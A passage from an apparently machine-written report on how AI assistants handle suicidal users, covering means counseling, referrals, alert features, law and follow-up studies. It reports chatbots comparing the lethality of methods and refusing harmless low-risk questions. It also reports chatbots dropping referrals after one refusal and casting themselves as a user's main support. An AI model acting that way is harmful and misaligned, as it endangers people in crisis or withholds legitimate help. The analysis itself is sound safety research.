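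Instead of assigning patients at random, the researchers used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a patient gets the assessment but does not otherwise affect the patient's risk. The method fails if that assumption is wrong. Clinicians who ask about lethal means may also be the ones who write safety plans and phone patients afterwards, and Boggs and colleagues acknowledge that such practices may have contributed to the result. A few questions alone are unlikely to produce a three-quarters reduction.

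Anestis and colleagues also concede that no data clearly show that voluntarily moving a firearm out of the home prevents suicide. They draw some support from research on court orders that remove guns from people in danger, which suggests that removal saves lives. Means counseling is still worth offering because it requires few resources and the reasoning behind it is sound, but the results for barriers and product bans don't show how well a conversation works.

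### Lock to Live

Lock to Live is a website that helps suicidal adults decide how to store firearms and medicines more safely. It explains why distance helps, asks about preferences such as cost, and lists storage options inside and outside the home, and people can use it anonymously. It is the closest thing to a test of means counseling by software, although its content is fixed and it doesn't converse with users.

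*An Interactive Web-Based Lethal Means Safety Decision Aid for Suicidal Adults* (Betz, Knoepke and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial of Lock to Live with 49 patients in four Colorado emergency departments. The researchers randomly assigned 33 patients to Lock to Live and 16 to a website with general information about suicide prevention. The Lock to Live group spent a median of six minutes on it, and 31 of the 33 used it without a relative, friend or clinician beside them. Almost all said they would recommend it and that it respected their values about firearms.

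Lock to Live's effect on storage is unknown. Of the fourteen people who reported on firearms both at the start and at follow-up, four of the seven in the Lock to Live group had moved to safer storage, compared with one of the seven in the control group. The difference is too small, and the people too few, for this to mean much. Right after using the websites, the two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought they were to change anything.

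A later project made the tool part of routine care at Kaiser Permanente Washington, a health system with about 700,000 members. Richards, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Firearm Access for Suicide Prevention*, report that 745 of 2,739 high-risk patients with a safety plan received it over two years. Use rose mainly after the health system added a link to the tool to its safety plan template, so clinicians no longer had to remember it. An assistant could offer the same link by default, so that the storage options came from a page that experts and gun owners had reviewed. The project did not measure whether patients reduced their access to firearms.

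### The conversation step by step

Richards and colleagues also asked 36 patients how a clinician should introduce Lock to Live. They wanted the clinician to ask permission, show compassion and leave the decision to them. Several worried about privacy, and one wanted "an assurance that you're not being turned in." Most also thought it would help to have someone walk them through the website, especially if they were already depressed.

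Suppose Ruth, whose safety plan lists her sister Bev, has reached the sixth step. She is calm and has no intent to act today. The assistant asks if they can talk about making her flat safer for nights like Friday. It explains that bad hours pass, and that keeping lethal means at a distance gives them time to pass. Ruth agrees.

The assistant then asks Ruth whether anything at home worries her on those nights, and adds that she doesn't need to say how she would use it. It asks about both medicines and firearms. *A Standard Protocol for the Clinical Management of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior* encourages US clinicians to ask specifically about firearms, even when a patient has not mentioned them. Ruth has no gun but keeps a drawer of old prescriptions, and the assistant does not need to know their names or amounts.

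The next step is temporary, and Ruth chooses it. She could put everything in a lock box, but she would have the key, so she prefers to ask Bev to take the drawer's contents away for a few months. Ruth still needs one of the medicines every day, so Bev will keep that one too and bring her a little at a time, as a pharmacist advises. The assistant asks whether Ruth feels safe with Bev and whether Bev has ever used something like this against her. It would ask a gun owner the same questions about whoever might keep the gun, and suggest asking a local gun shop or police department about the rules, since temporary storage laws vary by state.

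Finally, the assistant asks when this will happen, so that "soon" becomes a specific plan, such as "Bev is coming at six." If Ruth returns that evening, the assistant can ask whether Bev came. Until Ruth says she did, the assistant should assume the medicines are still in the drawer.

### Where safety talk has to stop

Means counseling brings an assistant closer to giving out dangerous information than any other part of a safety plan. People may ask about the same objects in nearly the same words whether they want to protect themselves or are planning an attempt, and one person may do both in a single evening. Whiteside describes how practical details can feel urgent and intrusive during a crisis, so a factual tone doesn't show that the person is safe.

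The assistant needs a boundary that doesn't depend on guessing why the person is asking. It can discuss storage, distance and who could help. It should never say how deadly something is, what amount is dangerous or how one method compares with another, even when the person says they're asking for safety reasons.

| What the person asks | What the assistant can offer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
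| How do I make my home safer for a bad night? | Ways to lock up or move all medicines and any firearms, and who could help | Any order of danger |
| Which of my medicines should I lock up? | All of them, including those bought without a prescription | Which ones matter most |
| How much of this is safe to keep at home? | A pharmacist or the prescriber, who can arrange smaller supplies | Any amount |
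| I've taken something. Will it hurt me? | The emergency number or a poison center, at once | Any estimate, including a reassuring one |
| My son is suicidal. What should I worry about most? | The same steps as for an adult, with the parent holding the keys | Any comparison of methods |

An assistant loses little by refusing to compare how lethal different means are, because good safety advice rarely depends on such comparisons. Runyan and colleagues debated whether to have parents lock up every medicine or only the most toxic ones, and noted that a selective message would need more training and might be harder for families to follow. An assistant has a further reason to recommend locking up every medicine, because telling someone that a certain product can stay on the shelf implies that it is less toxic than the others.

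When the assistant refuses, it should also offer a next step. If Ruth asks which of her medicines is the most dangerous, the assistant can say that it won't compare them, suggest giving them all to Bev, and ask whether she is thinking of using them tonight. A refusal alone would leave a frightened person with the medicines still in her drawer and no plan. Some nurses, students and worried parents will find the refusal annoying, but they can ask a pharmacist or a teacher. The section "Keeping track of risk over several hours" covers how an earlier disclosure should change the way the assistant interprets an innocent-looking request.

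### How chatbots have answered risky questions

Chatbots have not always kept to this boundary. *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* (Petrova, 2025) describes how Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues tested models from late 2024. Thirteen clinicians rated 30 questions by the risk that a direct answer could help someone harm themselves. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times, for a total of 9,000 replies.

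ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused every question in the highest risk category, such as requests for instructions. In the category just below, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. ChatGPT and Claude often answered questions about how lethal different methods were. Both had evidently learned to refuse requests for instructions but handled comparisons between methods as ordinary factual questions.

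The chatbots also failed to answer some safe questions. ChatGPT often gave no direct answer when asked for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and Gemini answered only 25% of the lowest-risk questions, such as those about statistics. A chatbot that refused more often would have done better on the dangerous questions but worse on the safe ones.

That test used models that are now long out of date, and it asked each question outside a conversation. Newer tests, such as the Transluce simulations of distressed users, suggest that the problem is now requests that are dangerous because of their context. Neither those simulations nor the study by Goel and colleagues shows how often current assistants compare methods for someone who cites safety as the reason for asking. Developers could test this by asking an assistant the questions in the table above, both at the start of a conversation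 and after a disclosure.

### Consent, distrust and being alone

An assistant can suggest a voluntary, temporary step and still respect the person's autonomy, because the person picks the step, decides when it ends and can change their mind. Some people object that an assistant has no business telling adults what to keep in their homes, which would be a fair complaint if it gave orders or kept raising the subject after a no. Deciding while calm also lets the person protect themselves from a choice they might make when they feel much worse. If they decline, the assistant can accept that, ask what they would be willing to do, and continue with the rest of the plan.

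Distrust over firearms is harder to address. Many gun owners fear that talking about suicidal thoughts will lead to losing their guns, and a company's chat log is less reassuring than a doctor's office. *Pilot implementation of a telehealth safety planning group intervention* cites research on what makes these conversations acceptable, including respect for gun ownership as an identity and a right, a clear reason for asking, and the involvement of trusted family and friends. An assistant can do some of this, but it should not promise confidentiality that the company doesn't provide, and it doesn't need to know how many guns someone owns or where they are. People also differ in whom they would trust to store a gun, so it is better to ask than to assume. In a national survey cited by Anestis and colleagues, 41% of gun owners and their families would consider storing a gun with a dealer in at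 least one circumstance, and 34% with the police.

The most serious objection is that advice to lock something away could lead someone who is alone and has high intent to fetch the very thing they should avoid. The assistant should not ask that person to handle it. They can instead go to a neighbor's home or anywhere with other people while they call or text a crisis line. If they can't leave or might act at once, they need to call the emergency number. Someone else can lock the item away once they arrive.

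Some patients in the CALM-ED project said that having nobody to help them was one reason they did not store their medicines safely. Others pointed out that the danger lay in ordinary household items. A pharmacy may take back unused medicines and dispense the rest in smaller amounts, but no similar arrangement covers everything in a kitchen, so for these people the plan has to rely more on its other steps.

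An assistant also can't check whether anything has changed. Most of the researchers couldn't either, because they relied on what people told them over the phone. But the CALM-ED callers could remind people of the plan, and they connected two patients who were still suicidal to a crisis line. An assistant should not ask for a photograph as proof, since taking one would bring the person back to the means. A message from Bev to Ruth saying "I've got them" is better evidence, and it means another person knows.

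### The transfer test for means counseling

Many of an assistant's users differ from the people in these studies. The clearest changes in storage came from parents acting for a child and from National Guard members whom the researchers had not selected for being suicidal. The suicidal adults in CALM-ED often made a plan but did not carry it out. An assistant will mostly talk to adults like them, often with no relative present.

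It is partly unclear whether the effect depends on a human. People were happy to use Lock to Live on their own, which suggests that the information doesn't need to come from a person. But several clinicians at Kaiser Permanente worried that the tool would replace conversation, and someone usually has to take the medicines or the gun away, which software can't do.

An AI assistant seems able to ask the questions faithfully, since they are few and simple. It is less certain that it can maintain the boundary, because it must do so every time, including after many turns and when the person has a sympathetic reason for asking. A single comparison of methods could contribute to a death, whereas a clumsy question about storage causes only brief irritation unless it prompts someone with high intent to go and find lethal means.

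In CALM-ED, a trained caller noticed when a plan had failed. When a plan made with an assistant fails, nobody will notice unless the person comes back or has told someone else, so it is important to involve a second person. With a calm adult, an assistant can reasonably raise the subject of lethal means, explain why distance helps, offer Lock to Live and help write a message asking a friend to come over. When intent is high, it should help the person get to other people rather than try to deal with the objects.

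## Connecting the person to human help

A referral is any recommendation to contact a person or service outside the conversation, while a handoff connects the user to a human helper. AI assistants now make referrals almost routinely but seldom make handoffs, which matter more to someone too frightened or ashamed to call.

An assistant or the company behind it has six main ways to involve another person. The table lists them from the one that does least to the one that does most.

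| Option | Benefit | Privacy cost | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a crisis line | The person knows where to find a trained listener | None beyond the chat itself | Brief annoyance, or a feeling of being brushed off |
| Helping the person decide whom to contact | They choose someone they might really call | The assistant learns about their relationships | A few unnecessary questions |
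| Drafting the message | They don't have to work out how to start | The recipient learns what the person chooses to send | Very low, because they can delete the draft |
| A one-tap connection | They have nothing to look up or dial | The service may see their number, and the company may record the tap | A button they ignore, or a call made by accident |
| Alerting a chosen contact | Someone may check on them even if they don't reach out | Company staff may review the chat, and the contact learns that self-harm came up | A frightened friend and an awkward explanation |
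| Alerting emergency services | Help may reach someone who can no longer ask for it | Strangers learn who they are, where they are and what they disclosed | Police at the door, a possible forced hospital stay and lost trust |

The first four options all require the person to act. The great advantage of an alert is that it can go out after they have stopped writing, but it also takes the decision away from them and so requires much better evidence of danger.

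Who the assistant should suggest contacting depends on the person in crisis and the hour. A friend can come round and stay the night but may be asleep. A crisis line answers at night, and some people find it easier to tell a stranger. When an assistant helps draft a message, it should make sure the recipient will understand it. Ruth planned to explain her "Bad night" text to Colin beforehand. Someone who doesn't know what that text means might not answer until morning, so a first message needs to be plainer, such as "I'm having thoughts of suicide and I don't want to be alone. Can you call me now?"

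### What crisis lines and text services offer

Crisis lines are hard to evaluate. Many callers are anonymous, so researchers can't find out how they fared, and nobody could ethically turn away a random half of them. Researchers can instead compare suicide deaths across a population before and after a service begins. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens* (2026) cites such a study, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in April 2026. The study linked the launch of the US 988 line to 11% fewer suicide deaths among young people than projected.

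The 11% figure can be credited to 988 only if the projection is right and nothing else lowered deaths in the same period. It also covers young people in general, whether or not they contacted 988. Dwight Holton, who heads Lines for Life, therefore goes too far in taking the result as proof that connecting to 988 reduces the risk of suicide. Still, the result is encouraging, and it concerns deaths, which few studies of brief interventions are large enough to measure.

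Text services suit people who are already typing and don't want to be overheard. *Suicidal Ideation Among Children and Young Adults* describes krisenchat, a free German service that young people can reach through WhatsApp or text message at any hour. Its volunteer counselors have professional backgrounds in health or social work and use set questions to assess risk. When someone seems acutely suicidal, the counselor calls an on-call team of doctors, psychotherapists, psychologists and social workers to decide what to do. An AI assistant could ask similar questions but has no such team to call.

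### How many people act on a referral

Most people who see a crisis number online don't use it. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% of them score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than one in ten go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Men make up about 40% of test-takers but only about 20% of the helpline's chat users.

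Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, tried to raise these numbers. They recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline, and asked them what put them off. Half then received a short message written for that barrier, with quotations from counselors and from someone who had sought help, and the other half received general advice. At the end, both groups could click a button to leave or a button to the helpline.

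Among the 772 who finished, these were the reasons for not wanting to talk to a counselor:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| My problems aren't serious enough | 27% |
| The helpline can't help me | 21% |
| I'm scared to talk about my feelings | 19% |
| I would rather solve it myself | 12% |
| I'm scared that people will find out | 11% |
| Other reasons | 10% |

The tailored messages did not lead more people to press the helpline button. In that group 33.1% pressed it, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. People who read a tailored message rated themselves slightly more likely to contact the helpline later, by 0.22 points on a five-point scale, but the helpline's anonymity made it impossible to check whether they did.

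The number of people in both groups who pressed the button may be more informative. Counting everyone who dropped out as not pressing it, at least 22% of the people recruited did so, more than twice the usual share who reach the contact page. The participants had volunteered for research, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But offering people a direct choice at the right moment, after asking what stands in the way, seems to work better than a link they have to find.

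Repeated automated offers of crisis services can also fail. *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)* (Coppersmith, Bentley et al., 2024) followed 74 US adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks. Whenever someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, a program with fixed replies asked whether they were still distressed, offered crisis services, asked what put them off and tried to correct any misconception. It ran 221 times for 36 people. They responded 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. They mostly said the services wouldn't help, they wanted to handle things themselves, or it would take too much time or effort.

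Because the threshold was low, many of the 36 were probably not in a crisis when the program appeared. The group was also so small that, even with a true rate of 8%, it would include no users about one time in twenty. An earlier and much larger trial found that a similar program increased the use of crisis services by 23%, according to Coppersmith and colleagues. That program made its offer only once, and people may well stop noticing an offer that arrives six times in two weeks.

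### What 17 chatbots did after a refusal

If most people don't follow a referral, users will often decline when an assistant suggests one. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined this situation in 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

Each conversation opened with one of 15 clinician-written disclosures, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. When the chatbot recommended outside help, the simulated user declined, first saying "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining until a reply contained no referral or the user had refused ten times, then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

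Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all of the referrals named a specific service, and 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. On this evidence, current chatbots almost always offer a crisis number after an explicit disclosure.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the person first refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight chatbots stopped after the first refusal at least half the time, but in 27% of all conversations the chatbot still made a referral after the tenth. A company's flagship models were no more persistent than its cheaper ones.

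The table gives percentages for seven of the chatbots. The first and last columns are percentages of conversations, and the middle two are percentages of replies after a refusal.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Referred again after the topic change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 99.9 | 2.0 | 99.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 11.0 | 82.0 |
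| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 82.6 | 97.0 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0 | 43.1 | 98.4 | 34.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0 | 19.2 | 83.5 | 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 | 100.0 | 76.0 |

A chatbot can stop referring a person to outside help and still keep checking for risk. All four Claude models in the test rarely urged outside help after a refusal but asked about safety in at least 90% of their replies. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help, in different words each time, but almost never asked whether the person was safe or offered to go on talking. A good crisis counselor would not follow either pattern.

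The test design may make the least persistent chatbots seem to have given up on the referral more completely than they had. Claude Opus 5.5 usually dropped the referral in its first reply after the user refused it, and the script then changed the subject, so the test shows little about how it would have continued a conversation about suicide. It returned to the referral after the topic change in 76% of its conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did, which is harder to defend.

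The chatbots rarely tried to find out why the person was refusing help. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 173 (2.0%) asked about barriers to seeking it. Chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). When one simulated user declined, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." The exact strength of the correlation is doubtful because a language model judged which replies presented the chatbot as support, and other models given the same replies found this behavior less often, one of them less than half as often.

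The seriousness of the disclosure made little difference to how long chatbots persisted. They persisted through an average of 4.3 refusals after a statement of intent and 3.0 after a passive wish to be dead. Severity made more difference once the subject had changed. Chatbots then gave another referral in 68% of conversations that began with intent, compared with 40% of those that began with a passive wish.

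In all five cases where Nepal and colleagues could compare two consecutive versions of a model, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines and slightly, from near the maximum, in Gemini Flash. Both Claude lines were already close to zero. The data don't show why persistence declined. Developers may have been trying to make their models less repetitive, which users would probably welcome, but nobody knows whether the decline helps or harms people in danger.

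All the tests used a programming interface with no system prompt. A consumer app may add instructions about suicide, or a banner that keeps a crisis number on the screen after the model has stopped mentioning it. The simulated user also went through the same list of refusals in every conversation, whatever the chatbot wrote, whereas real people hesitate, respond to what they are told and change their minds.

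No one knows how persistently an assistant should recommend human help. Nepal and colleagues find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. They cite research in which people with more severe symptoms tended to be the least willing to seek help, so a refusal doesn't show that the danger is low. But nobody has tested whether a fourth or an eighth recommendation leads anyone to call, or only leads them to stop mentioning suicide.

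### Asking what stands in the way

Question, Persuade, Refer (QPR) is a training program for gatekeepers, people such as teachers and colleagues who aren't clinicians but may meet someone at risk. Gatekeepers learn to bring up suicide openly, persuade the person to get help, and put them in touch with someone who can give it. In preparation for a workshop that Saltz and Leibowicz describe, one participant asked whether chatbots might be seen as equivalent to gatekeepers, who ask questions and direct people to care, rather than to emergency services.

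The comparison is useful mainly because of the middle step, persuasion. Chatbots question and refer, but nearly all the replies that Nepal and colleagues collected make no attempt to persuade. In gatekeeper training, persuading someone depends on finding out what discourages them from seeking help and helping to solve it, so repeating a helpline number without doing this is only another referral.

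The evidence for QPR is weaker than its popularity suggests. Nepal and colleagues cite a 2008 randomized trial that examined the program's effect on secondary school staff after a year. A change in staff does not establish that more students get help or that fewer attempt suicide. Nepal and colleagues also cite a review of programs to encourage help-seeking. Those programs improved people's attitudes towards getting help but did not, on average, lead more of them to seek it. The Dutch trial had a similar result, with a small rise in intention but no rise in use of the button.

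Both groups in that trial answered the barrier question and differed only in the prewritten text that followed, so the trial doesn't show that asking about barriers is useless. An assistant can respond to what the person wrote, check whether that helped, and offer a smaller step if it didn't. Whether this works better is untested, but asking one question takes little time.

Suppose Daniel tells an AI assistant that he has been thinking about killing himself. When the assistant asks him directly, he says he doesn't mean to do anything tonight. The assistant gives him a crisis line's number, but he says he would rather keep talking here. The assistant agrees and asks what puts him off calling. Daniel says those lines are for people in real danger and he would be wasting someone's time.

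This is the most common reason in the Dutch trial. The assistant tells Daniel that crisis lines also take calls from people who aren't in immediate danger, and that thoughts of suicide are reason enough to call. It asks whether texting would be easier. Daniel isn't sure, because he hates explaining himself from the beginning. The assistant offers to help him write two sentences to send first, and he pastes them into a text to the line.

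If he had said he was afraid the hotline would send the police, the assistant could not honestly have promised that it wouldn't, because hotlines sometimes call emergency services when they judge that a life is in immediate danger. The assistant could have suggested that he ask the counselor about this at the start, or helped him think of a friend to contact instead.

If Daniel still says no, the assistant can accept that for now, leave the number in view and keep listening. It should suggest human help again when something changes, such as when his messages become darker or he is about to leave the conversation. But if he says he is going to act on his suicidal thoughts, the assistant should keep bringing up emergency help, however often he declines, and ask whether anyone is nearby.

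The assistant also needs to be careful about the role it gives itself. It can offer company and still direct the person to other people by saying, "We can keep talking while you think about who else could be with you tonight." It may be unable to keep a promise to always be there, because the session can end or the service can fail.

### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a voluntary feature for adults that doesn't rely on the person in crisis to call for help. The company began rolling it out on May 7, 2026.

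1. The user names one adult in their settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver.
2. That adult receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, the user can ask someone else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious safety concern.
4. When they find one, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages them to get in touch themselves and suggests ways to begin.
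5. A small team of trained reviewers examines the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notification by email, text message or in the app.

The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. The notification includes a request to check in and a link to advice on difficult conversations, but no quotations or transcripts. The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

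One strength of this design is that both the user and the contact consent, and the user does so on a calm day, much as Ruth did when she put Bev in her safety plan. Another is human review, which matters because automated flags for something this rare are mostly wrong, as the worked example in "Recognizing risk and asking about it" showed. But review also means that a few strangers at the company see what may be one of the most private conversations a person ever has.

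The main weakness is slowness. A review that takes an hour may be fast enough for a crisis that builds over an evening, but many of the Innsbruck patients went from first thought to attempt within minutes. The contact may also be asleep or have their phone on silent. The fastest step is therefore the fourth, in which ChatGPT encourages the user to write to the contact themselves.

Leaving out the transcript protects the user but makes the message harder to interpret. Bev would not know whether Ruth had made a bleak remark or described a plan for tonight, so she would have to treat every notification as urgent, and after two false alarms she might stop doing so. Someone who regrets signing up can remove the contact during a crisis, or stop writing about suicide once ChatGPT mentions the alert. OpenAI acknowledges that a notification may not reflect what the person is experiencing, and its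 announcement includes no figures on how often reviewers are right. Until the company publishes some, Trusted Contact is a sensible addition to a safety plan but an unproven way to prevent attempts.

### Alerts to parents and other companies' schemes

Trusted Contact grew out of ChatGPT's parental controls, which can alert a parent when a linked teenager's account shows signs of acute distress. An adult chooses the person most likely to help, but a teenager's alert goes to whichever parent has linked an account. For many teenagers, that parent is the right person, who can sit with them and secure the medicines in the house. But if the crisis began with violence or rejection at home, an alert could put the teenager in more danger.

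California has tried to allow for both situations in a 2026 statute called Adam's Law, whose main duties begin on July 1, 2027. It covers companion chatbots that admit users under 18 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). If the company determines that a child faces a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child it is doing so, provided that notifying the parent doesn't risk serious harm to the child. Or it can give the child a streamlined way to connect directly with 988 or an equivalent line.

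A summary from the Office of Senator Padilla (2026), who wrote the bill, describes a requirement to notify a parent when there is a credible threat. Under the final text, a company can choose the direct connection instead at that point. If it knows that the child has gone on to seriously self-harm as a result of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable. Allowing this choice is sensible because a company usually can't tell which homes are safe. Asking the teenager which adult they would want told would be even better.

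Other companies had gone less far when Saltz and Leibowicz compared their public policies in February 2026. As far as the two could establish, none connected a suicidal user directly to a human. Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Anthropic relied on its crisis banner and had a partnership with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Meta supplied a classifier that outside developers could use to block harmful replies, and left the rest to them. xAI's Grok shared crisis resources, but reportedly not every time, and DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

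A company's written policy does not fully predict how its models behave. Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved roughly as Google's policy suggests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro offered to continue the conversation in 82.5% of its replies after a refusal and usually stopped referring people to human help within a few turns.

AI assistants lack what clinicians call a warm handoff, in which one helper puts the person directly in contact with the next. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than an electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. With the person's permission, an assistant could come closer to this by opening a chat with a crisis counselor and passing on a few lines that the person has read and approved, so that they don't have to repeat themselves. The counselor would need to know that the summary came from software and might be wrong.

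### Alerting emergency services

None of the companies in that comparison sent self-harm cases to the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it might report imminent threats against other people but would not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

The argument for alerting emergency services is strongest when someone writes that they have already hurt themselves and then stops answering. Their friends may not know, and an ambulance could save their life. A company that could send one and chose not to would find that decision hard to explain.

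A chat company often doesn't know where the person is, can't hear whether they are joking or quoting a song, and has no counselor to call them before sending emergency services. The people Saltz and Leibowicz consulted described this kind of "active rescue" as fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Fear of a forced hospital stay already keeps some people from calling helplines, and it could also keep them from confiding in an assistant.

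A handoff to a crisis line avoids part of this dilemma. It leaves the decision about emergency services to a trained person who can talk to the caller, judge the danger and often find a less drastic solution. For now, the assistant should urge someone in immediate danger to call the emergency number. It should also make clear that it can't call for them, so that they don't wait for help that isn't coming.

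### What the law requires, and what follows a refusal

California and New York require certain chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over many interactions. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that this definition probably covers some general-purpose assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

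Under SB 243, a company may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a hotline or text line if they express suicidal ideation, and the company must publish the protocol's details. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

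New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out a similar rule for "AI companions". The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer the user to a crisis service when it detects them. New York Legislature's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* defines self-harm to include self-injury without intent to die. The New York law gives users no right to sue. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. New York and California both also require reminders during long sessions, but California requires them only for minors.

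Neither statute specifies what a chatbot should do when the user declines a referral. All 17 chatbots in the September tests made the kind of referral these laws call for, including those that dropped the subject one message later. A regulator in New York might argue that dropping the subject so quickly isn't a reasonable effort to address suicidal ideation, but the statute sets no standard for such an effort.

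California's reporting rules may encourage companies to repeat referrals rather than help people reach a counselor. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and the state will publish the data. That count goes up when a chatbot repeats a hotline number to someone who has stopped reading, and it doesn't show whether anyone reached a counselor. A count of completed connections would be more informative, and companies could collect it without recording what the person and the counselor discussed.

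Adam's Law comes closest to regulating what a chatbot does after a refusal, though only for children. It will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or from discouraging the child from taking safety concerns to a professional or another appropriate adult. If a 15-year-old tells a chatbot "you're the only one I can actually talk to" and the chatbot agrees, the company could be in breach, even if the chatbot gave the 988 number in its first reply.

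## Following up after the crisis

Many people who turn down help during a crisis also turn it down afterwards. The Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto thought a letter might reach them. According to the National Elf Service, the idea came partly from his military service in World War II, when letters helped him feel remembered.

### Letters from someone the patient had met

*A randomized controlled trial of postcrisis suicide prevention* (Motto and Bostrom, 2001) followed 3,005 people who had entered one of nine psychiatric facilities in San Francisco between 1969 and 1974 because of depression or suicidal thoughts. A month after discharge, 843 of them had declined further treatment or dropped out of it. The researchers randomly assigned 389 of the 843 to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

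Each letter came from the researcher who had interviewed the patient in hospital for two to four hours. It contained little more than "we hope things are going well for you" and an invitation to write back. The researchers typed every letter individually, varied the wording and responded to anything the patient had written. They avoided asking for information or suggesting that the patient do anything. The letters came monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for another four years, 24 in all.

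| Time since discharge | Suicides, letters (389 people) | Suicides, no letters (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 years | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 5 years | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 15 years | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

After two years, the letters group had about half the suicide rate of the other group, or one fewer death for every 58 people. This is a remarkable result for so little effort, but the statistical evidence is fragile. The p-value of 0.043 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only for a difference in the hoped-for direction. A two-sided test would have given about 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05. Over the full five years, the difference was not significant even on the one-sided test. The abstract also describes a lower suicide rate in all five years, but that is true only of the running total. In the fifth year alone, four people in the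 letters group died by suicide and nobody in the other group did.

About a quarter of the people who received letters wrote back warmly. One called the sender "the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered" and concluded that the interest must be sincere. Eleven asked the researchers to stop sending letters, and they did.

### Calls, visits and postcards

The World Health Organization (WHO) tested a more active form of contact. In *Effectiveness of brief intervention and contact for suicide attempters*, Fleischmann, Bertolote and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 1,867 people who had attempted suicide in Brazil, India, Sri Lanka, Iran and China to one of two groups. Half received the usual care, which typically meant medical treatment and discharge without a psychological assessment. The others also had an hour-long session about suicidal behavior and ways to get help. Someone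 with clinical experience then called or visited them nine times over 18 months, including five times in the first 11 weeks.

After 18 months, two of the 872 people the researchers could trace in the contact group had died by suicide (0.2%), compared with 18 of 827 in the other group (2.2%). The researchers lost track of 50 people in the contact group and 118 in the other. This imbalance is unlikely to explain the result. I calculate that even if none of the 118 had died by suicide, six of the 50 would have to have done so for the difference to lose statistical significance.

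The cause of death is a bigger worry, because the researchers usually had to rely on what relatives told them. The trial recorded nine deaths from causes other than suicide in the contact group and four in the usual-care group, so relatives may have reported some suicides as other deaths. Homan and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias. Their pooled result for repeat attempts doesn't include it because it reported only deaths.

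A later paper on the same project, *Repetition of suicide attempts*, found no difference in further attempts between the contact group (7.6%) and the usual-care group (7.5%). I find it hard to see how nine contacts could prevent nine in ten suicides but no attempts. More of the contact group's attempts may have been counted, because that group had nine occasions to mention one and the usual-care group mainly had one, at 18 months. The trial is encouraging, but I don't expect another to find such a large effect on deaths.

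Trials of phone calls alone have had weaker results. *Effect of telephone contact on further suicide attempts*, a 2006 trial by Vaiva and colleagues, included 605 people discharged from 13 emergency departments in northern France after a suicide attempt. Some received a call after one month, some received one after three months, and the rest received only the usual treatment. Homan and colleagues list the one-month call as effective and the three-month call as ineffective, but each call group had fewer than 150 people, so the difference may be due to chance.

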